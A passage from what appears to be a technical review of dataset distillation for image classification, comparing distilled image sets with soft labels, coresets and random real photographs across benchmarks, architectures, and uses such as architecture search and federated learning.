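Cazenavette and colleagues' own method, *drifting*, does without a pretrained generator. It uses a pretrained encoder to turn real and synthetic images into features, then pulls each synthetic image towards the real images of its category and pushes it away from the other synthetic ones. In its simplest form, the movement of an image with features $x$ is

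$$V(x)=\sum_y w(x,y)\,(y-x)-\sum_{x'\neq x}w(x,x')\,(x'-x)$$

Here $y$ runs over the real images and $x'$ over the other synthetic images. The weights $w$ are larger for closer images and add up to 1 in each sum. The program adjusts the pixels so that the features move in this direction. Unlike distribution matching, which compares only averages, this method spreads the synthetic images across the category.

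A few images cannot cover a whole category on their own, so the program moves ten randomly altered views of each image at every step. With a single unaltered view, the final model's hard-label accuracy fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. Cazenavette and colleagues also calculated the share of real validation images that were close to a synthetic image, as measured by an encoder that had not guided the optimisation. With ten images per class, the share was 7.2% for SRe2L and 77.0% for the best version of drifting that, like SRe2L, started from noise.

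Although the final model was always a ResNet-18, images made with a ResNet-18 encoder unexpectedly gave lower accuracy with hard labels (17.6%) than images made with MoCo-v3, a transformer trained without labels (27.0%). Feature quality mattered more here than the encoder's similarity to the final model. Not every large encoder worked well. Images made with CLIP gave only 6.1%, though starting from RDED's images instead of noise raised this to 20.9%.

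### What the soft labels contribute

The table gives Cazenavette and colleagues' results for ten images per class on ImageNet-1K. In the middle column, each image has one fixed soft label. In the last column, a teacher provides a new label for every altered version of an image during training. D3HR is another diffusion method.

| Method | Hard label | One soft label | New label for every crop |
|---|---|---|---|
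| SRe2L | 8.1% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| RDED | 22.1% | 33.1% | 46.7% |
| FADRM+ | 20.5% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| Minimax Diffusion | 22.2% | 35.9% | 49.7% |
| D3HR | 23.7% | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| ManifoldGD | 27.6% | 41.2% | 51.5% |
| Drifting, from noise | 27.0% | 40.3% | 48.5% |
| Drifting, from real images | 28.9% | 41.7% | 49.6% |

Better labels raise every result and reduce the differences between methods. Most large-scale papers have reported their results in the last column's setting, which Cazenavette and colleagues point out amounts to knowledge distillation. Drifting's advantage over the methods without a generator is clearest when the teacher is not used in training.

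Dataset distillation used soft labels before these methods appeared. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) let the optimiser change the labels as well as the images. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) asked how much the images add once the labels are good. They picked real photographs at random and had a trained classifier label them. In one setup each photograph had a single soft label, and in another it had 300, one for each altered copy of the photograph, as in SRe2L. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

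| Images per class | Random photos, hard labels | Random photos, one soft label | Random photos, 300 soft labels | SRe2L, 300 soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 47.9% | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| 200 | 37.8% | 56.8% | 57.7% | 57.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, which use the same kind of labels. SRe2L's images did better than random photographs only at one image per class. Qin and colleagues also chose how long to train the teacher for each set size in the single-label version, which gave it an advantage.

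The result doesn't hold for all dataset distillation. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, random photographs with soft labels reached 62.1%, while trajectory-matched images reached 71.6% with hard labels and the best two-level method reached 75.3%. On small datasets, optimising the images clearly provides a benefit that a teacher's labels do not.

Qin and colleagues ran several tests on Tiny-ImageNet to find out what the labels encode. In the first, they sorted each label's probabilities from highest to lowest and swapped one of them with the last. Swapping a probability near the top made the student much less accurate, while swapping one further down made little difference. The useful information is therefore in the teacher's few highest probabilities, which reflect similarities between categories.

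The best teacher for a small set was one that had stopped training early. For one image per class, the best teacher came from epoch 11 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and had only 19.2% accuracy. Its top prediction for a photograph of a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of just 2%. By epoch 50, which was about the best stopping point for ten images per class, the teacher recognised the dog. Raising the temperature of a later teacher's labels did not work as well as using an early teacher, so the student benefits from the early teacher's cruder categories as well as its less confident probabilities.

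They then measured how many images a good label can replace. To match a weak teacher with 11% accuracy, a student needed about ten images per class when the labels gave all 200 probabilities, and about 40 when the labels gave only the top 32. With the best teacher for each set size, soft labels helped about as much as having six times as many images.

In the last of these tests, Qin and colleagues removed either the images or the label information for one category, much as Hinton and colleagues had removed the 3s from MNIST. When they removed all the category's images, accuracy on that category fell only a little, so a student can learn about a category from the labels of other images. When they kept those images but set the category's probability to zero in the labels of all other images, accuracy on the category fell to 0% at one image per class and began to recover only at 50 images per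 class. This may be partly because an early teacher gives a low probability even to the correct category, so a single label that includes the category does little to train the student to predict it.

These labels also worked for a larger network of the same family. Trained on 50 photographs per class, a ResNet-50 student reached 53.1% with labels from ResNet-18 and 53.2% with labels from another ResNet-50.

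Dey and colleagues varied the size and quality of sets of real images, and trained models with computing budgets equal to between 2 and 50 epochs on the full dataset. When every altered image got a new soft label, which made the supply of labels almost unlimited, accuracy depended mainly on the amount of computation. For the same budget, 50 to 100 random photographs per class did about as well as larger or better-chosen sets, and came close to the full dataset. The researchers therefore recommend against using this setting to judge distilled images.

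### The storage cost of soft labels

Each soft label for ImageNet-1K consists of 1,000 probabilities. Ten images per class with 300 labels each come to three billion probabilities, or about six gigabytes at two bytes each. In *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?* (2024), Xiao and He list 5.67 gigabytes of labels for 0.15 gigabytes of images. At 200 images per class, the labels take up 113 gigabytes and the images take up three. For ImageNet-21K, a larger version with many more categories, they report that the labels take up 200 times as much space as the images.

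The labels also take up far more space than the model that produced them, ResNet-18, whose roughly 11.7 million weights fit in less than 50 megabytes. Users could store this teacher instead of the labels and have it label the images during training, but this would add computation to every training run, and the distilled set would have to include a model as well as data.

Xiao and He argue that so many labels are needed because the images lack variety. Similar images need heavy alteration during training, and each altered version needs its own label. They make the images more varied, keep labels for fewer of the altered versions, and store only the highest outputs in each label. Five outputs with their category numbers take up ten numbers instead of 1,000. To get more out of each remaining label, they change its temperature during training. They report labels 78 times smaller for ImageNet-1K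 and 500 times smaller for ImageNet-21K, with accuracy at least as high as an earlier pruning method's. On ImageNet-1K, the labels then take up less space than the images.

### How far the data is still optimised for a learner

SRe2L adjusts its images according to how a trained classifier responds to them, which is different from what another network would learn from them. Drifting optimises how well the images cover the real ones, and RDED doesn't optimise pixels at all. With these methods, the results of training on the synthetic data influence the images only through the researchers' choice of settings. Yin and colleagues, for example, shortened the first stage because the final models did better.

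Giving up the feedback may make little difference to the labels. Qin and colleagues fixed a set of random photographs from Tiny-ImageNet and used two-level optimisation, with truncated backpropagation, to learn only the labels. With one image per class, the learned labels gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for the averaged labels of ten teachers. With ten images per class, the teachers' labels were better, at 30.1% against 25.0%. The learned labels for one image per class were most similar to those of teachers stopped at about epoch 13, close to the epoch that had worked best in the earlier tests. Qin and colleagues conclude that a teacher's knowledge is necessary for good labels. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that, when the images are fixed real photographs, optimising labels for a learner produces much the same labels as a partly trained teacher.

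Dey and colleagues again used some information about the learner to choose images. Their method, CA2D, first trains a network on the full dataset with the same amount of computation as the final model will have. It finds the images on which the network's predictions were still changing near the end of training, and uses these to select examples of suitable difficulty. It then crops these examples and stitches the crops together, as RDED does. With hard labels and 50 images per class, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 38.5% to 41.7%. Because the selection depends on how long the final model will train, a different training budget calls for a different set of images.

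## How distilled sets compare with real subsets and transfer to other networks

To evaluate a distilled set, researchers train a randomly initialised network on it and measure the network's accuracy on real test images. That accuracy depends on the images and also on the labels, augmentation, batch size, optimiser and length of training, which vary between papers. With ten images per class, a ResNet-18 and a soft label for every crop, SRe2L scores 21.3% on ImageNet-1K in Qin and colleagues' comparison, 30.9% in Dey and colleagues' and 33.5% in *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Cazenavette and colleagues obtained 40.6%. A new method could therefore appear to beat SRe2L by almost 20 points even if its images were no better.

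### How training settings inflate a score

*DD-Ranking* (2025), a benchmark for dataset distillation, lists the settings that 13 methods use to train the final model. The six methods designed for small images train for 1,000 epochs with plain gradient descent and batches of 256. The seven designed for large datasets train for 300 epochs with a variant of Adam and batches of 100 to 1,024. Without augmentation, the accuracy of RDED's ten images per class on ImageNet-1K fell from 42.0% to 15.3%, and that of EDC, another large-scale method, fell from 48.6% to 12.5%. Teacher labels can raise accuracy even when the images contain nothing useful, since networks trained on random noise with a teacher's soft labels did much better than chance.

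Published coreset results are hard to compare with either group because coreset papers usually train for as many weight updates as the full dataset would take, while distillation papers fix the number of epochs. For ten images per class, Xiao and colleagues list 300,000 updates for one coreset method and 24,000 for RDED.

The DD-Ranking team's remedy is to train on random real images with exactly the same recipe. Let $S$ be the distilled set, $R$ a random real subset of the same size and $T$ the full dataset. The benchmark's two basic measures are the *improvement over random* (IOR) and the *hard-label recovery* (HLR):

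$$\text{IOR}=\text{acc}(S)-\text{acc}(R),\qquad \text{HLR}=\text{acc}_{\text{hard}}(T)-\text{acc}_{\text{hard}}(S)$$

The first uses whatever labels and settings the method normally uses. The second uses hard labels only, and despite its name it measures the accuracy still missing, so lower is better. A *label-robust score* (LRS) combines them:

$$\alpha=\tfrac12\,\text{IOR}-\tfrac12\,\text{HLR},\qquad \text{LRS}=\frac{e^{\alpha}-e^{-1}}{e-e^{-1}}$$

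For trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, the improvement over random is 30.9 points and the missing accuracy is 23.7 points, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.036 and a score of about 28%. A set that fully matched the real data would score only about 40% here, so the combined score is harder to interpret than its two parts. An *augmentation-robust score* similarly combines the improvement over random with and without augmentation.

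The table gives the improvement over random in percentage points.

| Method and dataset | 1 image per class | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching, CIFAR-10 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| Distribution matching, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 16.1 | 12.7 |
| SRe2L, CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | −5.7 | −6.5 |
| RDED, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| SRe2L, ImageNet-1K | −1.5 | −15.6 | −13.2 |
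| RDED, ImageNet-1K | 1.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| EDC, ImageNet-1K | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The matching methods clearly beat random images on CIFAR-10. Of seven methods tested on ImageNet-1K at three sizes, only RDED with one image per class did so. The size of the dataset cannot fully explain this difference, because SRe2L also lost to random images on CIFAR-10. The procedure may slightly favour random images, because with soft labels the learning rate was tuned for them, while each distillation method kept its published rate.

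### Seven distillation methods against four ways of choosing photographs

In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026) make the broadest comparison of distilled sets with coresets. They tested seven recent distillation methods on ImageNet-1K and two of its subsets: ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories, and ImageNette, which has ten that are easy to tell apart. Six of the methods use a diffusion model, and one of these, labelled DiT, only draws samples from it. The seventh method, FADRM+, optimises pixels against several classifiers.

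The four alternatives use real photographs:

- *Random* draws them at random within each category.
- *Clustering* groups each category's photographs by their features and scores each one by its distance from the nearest group centre.
- *AUM*, short for "area under the margin", trains a ResNet-18 on the full dataset for 60 epochs. A photograph's score is the network's output for the correct category minus its highest output for any other, averaged over the epochs. A low score marks a hard or mislabelled photograph.
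- *Concepts* calculates a similar score with a small linear classifier, whose inputs measure how well each photograph matches a list of verbal descriptions.

The last three methods discard the hardest photographs and then sample evenly across the remaining levels of difficulty.

Mittal and colleagues trained every final model in three ways: with hard labels, with soft labels from one ResNet-18 teacher, and with hard labels combined with soft labels from four teachers. The hard-label recipe came from the papers on two of the distillation methods, MGD3 and ManifoldGD. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-1K, with results for 10 and 50 images per class separated by a slash.

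| Training data | Hard labels | One teacher | Four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCP | 14.6 / 34.9% | 41.8 / 58.9% | 47.5 / 58.3% |
| D3HR | 14.1 / 31.2% | 42.8 / 58.8% | 47.7 / 57.7% |
| Minimax Diffusion | 14.5 / 32.5% | 44.1 / 58.7% | 49.2 / 57.9% |
| DiT | 12.9 / 31.2% | 41.9 / 58.5% | 48.3 / 57.4% |
| MGD3 | 13.5 / 39.2% | 45.9 / 60.3% | 50.1 / 59.5% |
| ManifoldGD | 15.6 / 39.3% | 46.0 / 60.4% | 51.2 / 59.8% |
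| FADRM+ | 9.6 / 18.6% | 46.0 / 58.5% | 48.9 / 56.6% |
| Random | 9.3 / 39.2% | 44.6 / 60.6% | 50.8 / 60.5% |
| Clustering | 16.7 / 42.5% | 46.5 / 60.9% | 51.2 / 60.7% |
| AUM | 18.9 / 43.5% | 46.9 / 60.9% | 51.4 / 60.5% |
| Concepts | 15.0 / 42.6% | 46.4 / 61.0% | 51.2 / 60.6% |

With hard labels, AUM beat the best distilled set by 3.3 points at ten images per class and by 4.2 points at 50. With teachers, the best distilled sets and the best coresets were within about a point of each other. At 50 images per class, random photographs matched or beat nearly every distilled set, whatever the labels. With hard labels, these photographs gave 39.2% accuracy, almost twice the 20.4% that Qin and colleagues reported for the same network and number of photographs. This gap again shows how much the training recipe matters.

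The next table gives the best result of each kind on the smaller datasets. The final model is ResNet-18, except for ImageNette with hard labels, where it is a ten-layer ResNet.

| Dataset and labels | Best distilled set | Random | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, hard | 24.7 / 49.5% | 16.1 / 43.5% | 28.1 / 53.0% |
| ImageNet-100, one teacher | 30.2 / 63.8% | 27.7 / 66.2% | 32.9 / 66.7% |
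| ImageNet-100, four teachers | 46.3 / 74.0% | 40.8 / 73.3% | 48.0 / 74.3% |
| ImageNette, hard | 63.2 / 77.8% | 52.7 / 75.2% | 60.7 / 81.0% |
| ImageNette, one teacher | 63.4 / 83.3% | 61.4 / 85.8% | 65.5 / 85.1% |
| ImageNette, four teachers | 67.1 / 84.6% | 63.6 / 84.8% | 65.9 / 84.7% |

Distilled sets outperformed coresets only on ImageNette at ten images per class, with hard labels or four teachers. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the best distilled sets match or trail coresets on the larger datasets. The ImageNet-100 results are less certain because some methods had no published set for it. For those methods, Mittal and colleagues used the relevant categories from the ImageNet-1K set, which was not designed for the smaller task.

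AUM's lead at ten images per class also depended on tuning. Mittal and colleagues tried discarding between 10% and 90% of the hardest photographs, and kept the share that gave ResNet-18 the best hard-label accuracy. Over this range, AUM's accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and it passed ManifoldGD's 15.6% only when at least 70% of the photographs were discarded. AUM's lead at 50 images per class is more secure, because every setting gave between 40.4% and 43.5%, better than all seven distilled sets.

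### Coverage and construction time

Mittal and colleagues also measured how well each set covers the real images and how varied its own images are. Within a category, *representativeness* is the similarity between the worst-covered validation image and the closest image in the set. *Diversity* is one minus the similarity of the two most alike images in the set. With 50 images per class and ResNet-18 features, AUM scored 0.66 for representativeness and 0.099 for diversity, compared with 0.65 and 0.080 for ManifoldGD and 0.62 and 0.078 for FADRM+. AUM was the most diverse in all five feature spaces they tried, though ManifoldGD was slightly more representative in one.

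The differences in coverage between AUM and the diffusion methods are small, and each measure depends on a single image or pair. Good coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy. FADRM+ covered the real images worst but tied for the highest accuracy among the distilled sets at ten images per class with one teacher.

Construction times for ImageNet-1K, in hours, were as follows:

| Method | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
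|---|---|---|
| ManifoldGD | 12.8 | 51.7 |
| MGD3 | 11.8 | 50.7 |
| FADRM+ | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| DiT | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| AUM | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Concepts | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clustering | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A coreset method scores every photograph once and can then produce a set of any size, whereas distillation takes longer the more images it produces. Coresets were therefore faster than all the listed distillation methods at 50 images per class, but DiT was the fastest at ten. The times exclude the training of models that anyone can download, including the diffusion model, so they understate the total computing time for methods that rely on it.

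### Where distilled sets still lead

The methods with the clearest advantage on small images match gradients, training trajectories or average features, or solve the inner loop with a kernel. Mittal and colleagues' seven methods include none of these. Dey and colleagues found that trajectory matching and its difficulty-aligned version beat both random images and coresets at every size they tested on Tiny-ImageNet with a small convolutional network.

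Very small sets are another possible exception. With five images per class on ImageNet-1K and one teacher, FADRM+ reached 34.2%, compared with 32.1% for AUM and 29.2% for random photographs. With one image per class, AUM was slightly ahead of the distilled sets. However, Mittal and colleagues took these images at random from the sets of 50, so they did not test how well a method performs when it optimises a set specifically for one or five images per class.

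The comparison also leaves out Cazenavette and colleagues' drifting method. In their tests with hard labels and ten images per class, drifting beat ManifoldGD by 1.3 points, while AUM beat ManifoldGD by 3.3 points in this comparison. But ManifoldGD scored 27.6% with their recipe and 15.6% with the one used here, so we can't tell from the two margins whether drifting or AUM is better.

Two other comparisons included RDED, which stitches together pieces of photographs. With hard labels, Dey and colleagues found it ahead of the best coreset at 10 images per class (14.3% against 12.2%), about level at 50 (38.5% against 38.1%) and behind at 100 (44.4% against 47.2%). Xiao and colleagues found it slightly behind the best coreset at 10 and 50 images per class, and slightly ahead at 100. In both studies, the methods that optimise images from noise did worse than randomly chosen photographs.

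Xiao and colleagues' own method, PCA (for "prune, combine and augment"), selects easy photographs, shrinks several whole ones into each new image, and changes the augmentation so that a random crop never spans two photographs. With hard labels and ten images per class, random photographs gave 4.6%. Selecting easy ones raised this to 12.2%, combining them to 14.4%, and the new augmentation to 22.8%. Combining and augmentation together produced more than half of the improvement over random photographs, and the largest single gain came from the augmentation, which is a change to training.

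Real images also did better in a newer test on object detection, where a network must find and name every object in a picture. In *Room for Supervision* (Gan, Zhu and Zhang, 2026), a program selects photographs and packs them together using only the sizes and categories of the labelled objects, without running a neural network. A common detector trained on a set 0.25% the size of the standard COCO dataset reached an average precision of 12.0, compared with 7.8 when trained on a set made by OD³, an earlier distillation method. But OD³ also assembles pieces of real photographs, so this result provides little evidence about the value of optimising pixels.

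### Transfer to other architectures

Researchers test transfer by making a distilled set with one architecture, the proxy, and training other architectures on it. *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a three-layer convolutional network as the proxy. This network has instance normalisation, which rescales the values for each image separately, while batch normalisation uses statistics from many images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with ten images per class. VGG-11 is an older, deeper convolutional network.

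| Final model | Distribution matching | Gradient matching with augmentation | Trajectory matching | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as proxy | 49.5% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 86.6% |
| Same, batch normalisation | 46.2% | 43.3% | 47.3% | 88.5% |
| VGG-11, instance normalisation | 41.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% | 88.1% |
| VGG-11, batch normalisation | 43.8% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-18, instance normalisation | 37.4% | 42.0% | 44.7% | 92.6% |
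| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 39.4% | 38.0% | 42.3% | 93.7% |

Of the networks compared, ResNet-18 performs best when trained on the full dataset but usually worst when trained on distilled images. Trajectory matching loses the most accuracy when its images are used to train a different network. Its lead over distribution matching shrinks from 14 points on the proxy's architecture to three points on ResNet-18 with batch normalisation.

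These drops overstate the effect of changing the architecture, because some networks do worse on any small distilled set. *MetaDD* (2024) defines the loss in a way that removes this difference. If $A(u,v)$ is the accuracy of architecture $v$ when it trains on images made with proxy $u$, the loss is

$$\Delta(v\mid u)=A(v,v)-A(u,v)$$

Calculating the loss requires a second set, distilled with $v$ as the proxy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did this for the small network with batch normalisation. The network reached 54.2% accuracy when trained on trajectory-matched images made with itself as the proxy, and 47.3% when trained on those made with the instance-normalised proxy. The loss is therefore about seven points, compared with the 16-point fall in accuracy in the table.

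The accuracy lost in transfer varies with the method and the size of the set. In *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025), KIP with ten images per class gave 47.6% accuracy on a small convolutional network but 24.4% on AlexNet. *Exploiting Inter-sample and Inter-feature Relations in Dataset Distillation* (2024) reports a much smaller spread with 50 images per class, from 67.3% to 69.0% across four architectures, including ResNet-18. Larger sets also transferred better in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' experiments. For trajectory matching, the accuracy gap between the proxy's architecture and ResNet-18 with batch normalisation shrank from 21 points at ten images per class to 13 at 50.

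Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the images overfitting to how the proxy trains, because accuracy falls as the final model becomes less similar to the proxy. On trajectory-matched images, a final model with the proxy's architecture reached 63.5%, one twice as wide reached 64.8%, and one with an extra layer reached only 59.0%. Matching the proxy's type of normalisation also often helped, but not always. With 50 images per class, for example, gradient-matched images made with instance normalisation worked better on versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-11 that used batch normalisation.

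Tests on transformers need a comparison with real images, because transformers often do badly on small datasets, whether real or distilled. Mittal and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ten images per class with labels from a ResNet-18 teacher. Its accuracy was 19.8% with FADRM+ images and 23.9% with random photographs, although FADRM+ had beaten random photographs by 1.4 points when the final model was a ResNet-18. ManifoldGD, whose images come from a generator, still beat random photographs on Swin, with 26.2%. These results suggest that optimising pixels against convolutional classifiers helps other convolutional networks more than it helps transformers. AUM gave the highest accuracy on Swin, 27.2%, even though it also used a ResNet-18 to choose its photographs.

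One remedy is to use several proxies. *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* (2024) draws the proxy from a pool of models but chooses one main model 90% of the time, because this worked better than choosing all the models equally often. It also adds knowledge distillation when training the final model.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, ELF, that leaves the images unchanged but trains the final model to reproduce a trained proxy model's intermediate features and to predict labels from them. For trajectory-matched images, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 with batch normalisation from 42.3% to 50.2%, and that of VGG-11 with instance normalisation from 49.0% to 61.2%. ELF requires distributing the proxy with the data, and part of the gain comes from knowledge distillation from that proxy.

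### What distilled images retain

In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined sets of 100 images distilled from CIFAR-10 by four methods: gradient matching, trajectory matching, distribution matching, and a two-level method that differentiates through training. They first reversed the usual test by training networks on real images and using them to classify the distilled ones. Networks of four architectures classified the distilled images well, especially those from trajectory matching and the two-level method. The distilled images therefore contain category features that different networks can recognise, even though they are much less effective at training those networks.

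Distilled images don't behave like additional photographs during training. Some of their pixel values lie outside the range of a normal image, and forcing them back into range lowered the two-level method's accuracy from 58% to 44%. When Yang and colleagues added 2 to 50 real images per class to ten distilled ones, the final model's accuracy sometimes fell. More real data normally helps, so the distilled images seem to depend on training conditions close to those they were optimised under.

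The information in distilled images resembles what a network learns early in training. Yang and colleagues compared each network trained on distilled images with two kinds of network that had about the same accuracy. One kind had trained fully on a small random subset of the real data, and the other had trained on all the real data but stopped early. For all four distillation methods, the predictions of the networks trained on distilled images agreed more often with those of the networks that had stopped early.

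A second test followed one network through 300 steps of training on real images, about one and a half epochs. Its accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test images kept rising. For trajectory matching and the two-level method, the loss on the distilled images also became nearly flat, so further training on them would have barely changed the network. These results fit the evidence that small sets work best with labels from a partly trained teacher. They may not hold for much larger sets, which can also store what networks learn later in training.

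Individual distilled images can still carry specific information. Yang and colleagues removed one distilled image at a time, retrained the network, and recorded how much its loss changed on each real test image. They used a vision-language model to describe the test images. One distilled car mainly affected the recognition of yellow cars, and another affected cars in parking lots and garages. The effects were similar when they retrained with a different random seed, and moderately similar when 100 real images replaced the other 99 distilled ones. Visual similarity between the distilled image and the test images predicted these effects only weakly, so the information in a distilled image is hard to judge by looking at it.

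## Where a distilled set saves computation

Making a distilled set takes computation, which its users recover only if they train on it often enough. Let $C$ be the cost of making the set, $c_T$ the cost of one training run on real data, and $c_S$ the cost of one run on the distilled set. Distillation pays when the number of later training runs $N$ satisfies

$$N>\frac{C}{c_T-c_S}$$

*Boost Self-Supervised Dataset Distillation via Parameterization, Predefined Augmentation, and Approximation* (2025) timed six image distillation methods on CIFAR-100, and they took between 78 and 313 minutes on one desktop graphics card.

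### Working out the break-even point

*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) reports using synthetic data to test 800 candidate network designs for CIFAR-10. Preparing the data generator took 8 hours on one graphics card, and testing the candidates took another 8 hours, or 36 seconds each. The usual test trains each candidate on real data for 100 epochs, which takes about 300 times as long, or three hours. The synthetic data saves almost three hours per candidate, so after three candidates the time saved exceeds the preparation time.

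However, the synthetic data gave a less accurate ranking of the candidates than 100 epochs of training on real data. A fairer comparison is with the fastest use of real data that gives an equally good ranking. By Such and colleagues' main measure, three epochs on real data ranked the candidates about as well as the synthetic test, but took nine times as long. Against that baseline, synthetic data saves about five minutes per candidate, and the break-even point rises from three candidates to 100. Testing all 800 takes a total of 16 hours with synthetic data and 72 with real data.

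When the aim is a finished model, distillation can save time compared with training on the full dataset, but not compared with training on a small set of well-chosen real photographs. Cazenavette and colleagues report that a linear probe trains in a few minutes on their distilled images and in up to a day on the full dataset. Peng and colleagues found that making the images with DINO-v2 took about seven hours, so on comparable hardware a single training run could make up that time. However, accuracy on ImageNet-1K is eight points lower than with the full dataset. A probe also trains in minutes on a thousand real photographs chosen near the category averages, though its accuracy is 5.5 points lower than with the distilled images.

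Coresets also have a break-even point. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) considers a selection method that uses as much energy as one full ImageNet training run. Removing a quarter of the images saves 24 to 33% of the energy per run, so the savings offset the energy used for selection after three or four runs. Random selection has no such energy use to offset, so it saves energy from the first run.

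### Architecture search

Architecture search trains many candidate networks and compares them to find a good design. Distilled data suits this task because the search only has to rank the candidates correctly. The best candidate is then trained on the full real dataset, so low accuracy during the search is acceptable.

The generative teaching network by Such and colleagues is a neural network that produces training images from random noise and a label. The outer loop adjusts this generator's weights instead of the images. Each round trains a new proxy with random weights and random layer widths, so the generator can't tailor its images to one proxy. The best version also learned a fixed sequence of inputs for the generator, which determined the images in each batch and the order of the batches.

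For CIFAR-10, the candidate networks trained for 128 steps on batches of 128 images. That is about 16,000 images in total, a third of the real training set, so the saving comes more from the small number of steps than from the size of the set. Training the generator on the candidates themselves was too slow, so Such and colleagues used small five-layer convolutional networks as proxies.

The synthetic test's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the 100-epoch test's ranking across all candidates, and 0.56 among the half that the synthetic test ranked highest. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Three epochs of training on real data gave 0.52. If that figure covers all candidates, it should be compared with 0.36, and real data ranked the candidates better.

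The search still found a good design, with an error rate of 3.84% after full training, and took 0.67 days of graphics-card time. A search that used real data took 10 days and found a design with an error rate of 3.88%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Weight sharing, which speeds up a search by letting candidates reuse one another's weights, reached 3.92% in 0.25 days. Such and colleagues compared training on their images with ordinary training on real data, but not with training on a coreset or a fixed random subset.

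Later studies included these baselines, and distillation performed poorly. *DC-BENCH* took 100 designs from NAS-Bench-201, a database of how 15,625 networks perform on CIFAR-10. K-Center, the coreset method in the comparison, picks images so that every real image lies close to a chosen one.

| Training data | Rank correlation | True accuracy of the top-ranked design |
|---|---|---|
| Random real images | −0.06 | 91.9% |
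| K-Center | 0.11 | 91.8% |
| Gradient matching | −0.19 | 86.4% |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | −0.37 | 73.5% |
| Distribution matching | −0.37 | 92.2% |
| KIP | −0.50 | 92.9% |
| Trajectory matching | −0.09 | 73.5% |
| Full dataset | 0.75 | 93.5% |

All five distilled sets ranked the designs less accurately than random images did. KIP's top choice was good even though its ranking was closer to reversed than correct, so the last column partly reflects luck. One likely reason for the negative correlations is that large networks need more data. A design can outperform others when trained on 50,000 images but fall behind them when trained on a few hundred, as ResNet-18 did in the transfer tests.

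Gradient matching had earlier scored 0.79, but on an easy test, a set of 720 small convolutional networks. *Data-to-Model Distillation* (2024) reports that every method it compared on such a set, including a random subset, ranked the networks reliably. *DataDAM* (2023) also tested NAS-Bench-201 with a random baseline and concluded that using distilled data to guide model design remains a significant challenge.

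Two papers report better results. *Dataset Distillation via Adversarial Prediction Matching* repeated the NAS-Bench-201 test with 50 images per class and reports a much higher correlation than with random images or earlier distilled sets. Its ranking was about as good as that from training for 20 epochs on the full dataset (a correlation of 0.52), and the search took a tenth of the time, not counting the time to make the set. *Calibrated Dataset Condensation for Faster Hyperparameter Search* (2024) optimises the set specifically to preserve the ranking. It reports better rankings than random selection, K-Center, herding and five standard distillation methods.

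### Continual learning

A network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is to keep a few old examples and mix them into later training. A distilled set can serve as those examples. For CIFAR-100, a distilled set with 20 images per class would contain 2,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the full training set.

*TGDD* (2025) tested memories of this size, with the categories arriving in 5 or 10 stages. It reports a clear gain over the coreset method herding and four other distillation methods. All the tests used a small convolutional network.

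The break-even condition is harder to meet here, because each new task requires another round of distillation and the network may use the result only a few times. The set mainly saves memory. *Data-Distill-Net* (2025) reduces the extra computation by keeping the stored images fixed and learning only their labels. A small additional network produces these labels using both the current task and the previous memory. Learning only the labels is also meant to reduce overfitting.

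### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without pooling their data, normally by sending model updates to a server over many rounds. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* describes two methods that send synthetic data instead of updates. With DOSFL, each participant sends a synthetic dataset once, while FedSynth keeps the usual rounds.

Sending a distilled set instead of model updates saves more communication when the model is larger. Ten CIFAR-10 images per class contain 307,200 numbers, about as many as the 320,000 weights of the small convolutional network common in this research, so sending the images once takes about as much data as one round of updates. A single update for ResNet-18, with its 11 million weights, is about 36 times as large as the image set. However, each participant has to run the distillation, possibly on a weak device. *CEDD-optimizer*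 (2026) models the total resource use of such devices as the sum of energy, data transfer and storage.

Sets that work well separately may work less well together. Li, Ogawa and Haseyama (2026), in *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation*, show this with a one-weight model. Two participants have losses with the same minimum but different curvatures, 1 and 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. A training step multiplies the distance to the minimum by one minus the learning rate times the curvature. Each participant makes a synthetic set that does the work of two real steps in one:

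| Data | Curvature of the real loss | Distance left after two real steps | Synthetic curvature for the same result in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 1 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| Participant B | 3 | 0.49 | 5.1 |
| Both together | 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 |

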